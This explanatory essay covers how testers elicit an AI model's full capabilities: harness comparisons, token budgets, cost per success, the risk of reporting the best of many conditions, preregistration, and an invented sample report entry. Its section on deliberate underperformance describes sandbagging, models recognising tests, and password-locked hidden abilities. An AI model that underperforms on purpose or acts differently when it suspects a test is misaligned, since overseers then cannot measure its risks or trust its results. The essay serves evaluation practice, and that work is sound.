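METR (2026) investigated a common complaint that it tests models in simple, general harnesses even though developers have built better ones for their own models. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a basic harness, with the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in the Triframe harness with GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

METR estimated how long a task each combination could handle, then repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how often the developer's harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

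METR's checks make this null result more convincing than most. METR read transcripts of tasks on which the developers' harnesses had done much worse, found correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. It also looked for cheating. When it seemed that Opus 4.5 might need more tokens in Claude Code, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the result barely changed.

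METR's result doesn't rule out a modest difference. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, which suggests that a harness made for conversation may not suit a test without people. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, changing the harness added 36 points or more to Astra's score. METR probably saw no such gain because its simple harnesses already let the models use what they had learned.

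Comparing only scores can also miss differences in token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. For the same model, success rates differed between harnesses by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. With a tight token limit, the harness that used the most tokens per solved task would probably have scored much lower.

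### Channel problems and deliberate underperformance

A model could also score low because it is deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. In an experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag and concluded that OpenAI would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when instructed to, but not that it does so without instruction. However, models increasingly recognise tests. Compared with other recent Claude models, the two Claude 5.2 models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

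Harmless tasks can help show whether a channel problem explains a low score, because a channel problem should affect the same format whatever the topic. Suppose a model scores 35% from pictures and 60% from text on a test of a dangerous skill. The tester then gives it harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same two formats. If it scores 45% from pictures and 70% from text, the gap is 25 points on both tests, and a channel problem is the simplest explanation. If it scores 70% in both formats, a general difficulty with pictures can't explain the gap on the dangerous test.

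Suppose instead that the model does badly on the dangerous topic in every format but well on everything else. It may be underperforming deliberately, refusing, or lacking knowledge of the topic because its developer removed such material from the training data. Evaluators can find open refusals by reading the answers, and should be able to avoid most of them by testing a helpful-only version of the model.

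Further training can help with the rest. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring the ability out without it. Further training worked best. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, they could tell when a method missed it. But a model that has learned to underperform in some other way might respond differently, and training can also teach a model something new.

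The comparison with harmless tasks may not reveal deliberate underperformance, because a model might underperform on everything, or treat a certain format as a sign that it is being tested and underperform whenever that format is used. So testers also use evidence other than scores. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate mistakes, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. When METR judged the risk from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also used the model's written reasoning and information from OpenAI about how it had trained and tested the model.

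### When to stop

A tester can always try one more channel, but each one adds to the cost of testing. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, running 100 tasks five times costs $5,000 for one condition and $20,000 for four. Success on these tasks rose by about the same number of points each time the limit doubled, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before.

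AISI and the testing company Irregular suggest looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a low limit costs $4 per run and gives 10% success, a medium one costs $10 and gives 40%, and a high one costs $25 and gives 50%. The costs per success are then $40, $25 and $50, so the medium limit is the most economical. But a tester who went no higher than the medium limit would miss the extra 10 percentage points of success at the high limit, a serious omission if a determined attacker could afford it.

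For an upper bound on harm, it is better to check whether the score is still rising as the token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if its last doubling in tokens adds less than about 0.3 points, which is equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. With 500 runs, two late successes would exceed that. A flat curve is also evidence only about the set-up tested, since another tool or prompt could start it rising again. More effort doesn't always raise the score, either. According to a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best on one business simulation at high effort, not maximum effort.

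Reporting only the best result from many channels can also overstate a model's score. Suppose ten channels suit a model equally well, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 4.6 points too high. A company choosing a product set-up should pick the channel using half of the test items and report its score on the other half. A tester looking for dangerous abilities should still act on the highest score, but with a wider uncertainty interval to allow for the number of channels tried.

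The best protection is to set the test conditions in advance and report all of them. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering AI evaluations before running them. Testers can still follow METR's advice to study failures and fix them. They can experiment freely on practice tasks, then write down the final conditions and run them on tasks they haven't used. If they later think of another channel, they can add it and label it as a later addition.

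### A model report entry

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out how the testers elicited those abilities is only a claim about a test configuration. A useful report therefore gives each condition its own score, as ARC Prize's policy allows for its two harnesses. Here is an entry for an invented test of 400 computer-network plans, each with one weak point that the model must name in its own words. The developer adds safeguards if the model finds at least half of the weak points in any condition.

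**Claim to be tested:** Model K finds fewer than half of the weak points, even with suitable input and tools.

**Conditions, all fixed before the first run:**

| Condition | Right | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the plan | 124 | 31% | 26.5–35.5% |
| K's own transcript of the picture | 196 | 49% | 44.1–53.9% |
| Plan as text | 232 | 58% | 53.2–62.8% |
| Text, code tool and ten times the token limit | 256 | 64% | 59.3–68.7% |

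K's channel gap, its text score minus its picture score, is 27 points (95% interval 22 to 32). K got 112 plans right in both versions, 120 only from text, 12 only from the picture, and 156 in neither. Reading accounts for 9 points of the gap, and working directly from the picture accounts for the other 18.

**Checks:**

- On 200 harmless plans of bus networks, K scored 52% from pictures and 80% from text, so the gap follows the format.
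- With the plan removed, K scored 3%, so the questions give away very little.
- A much weaker model scored 9% from text and 11% with the code tool and higher limit, so the tool does not supply the answers.
- The testers read 50 failures from each condition and found no right answers marked wrong. K refused two questions in the text condition. Counting both as right would raise that score to 58.5%.
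- In the last condition, 9 of the 144 failures reached the token limit.

The results support the conclusion that the claim is false and the developer should add the safeguards, because K finds more than half of the weak points when it receives the plans as text. Its highest score is 64%, with an interval of 58% to 70% after adjusting for picking the best of four conditions. The 64% is a lower bound on what K can do, because some runs were cut off and other set-ups might produce higher scores. The 31% applies only to uses in which K must work from pictures.

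If K's highest score had been 38%, the testers could have written that they found no sign of K reaching 50% in these four conditions. To justify leaving out the safeguards, they would also have needed evidence that a likely attacker couldn't raise K's score by another 12 points.
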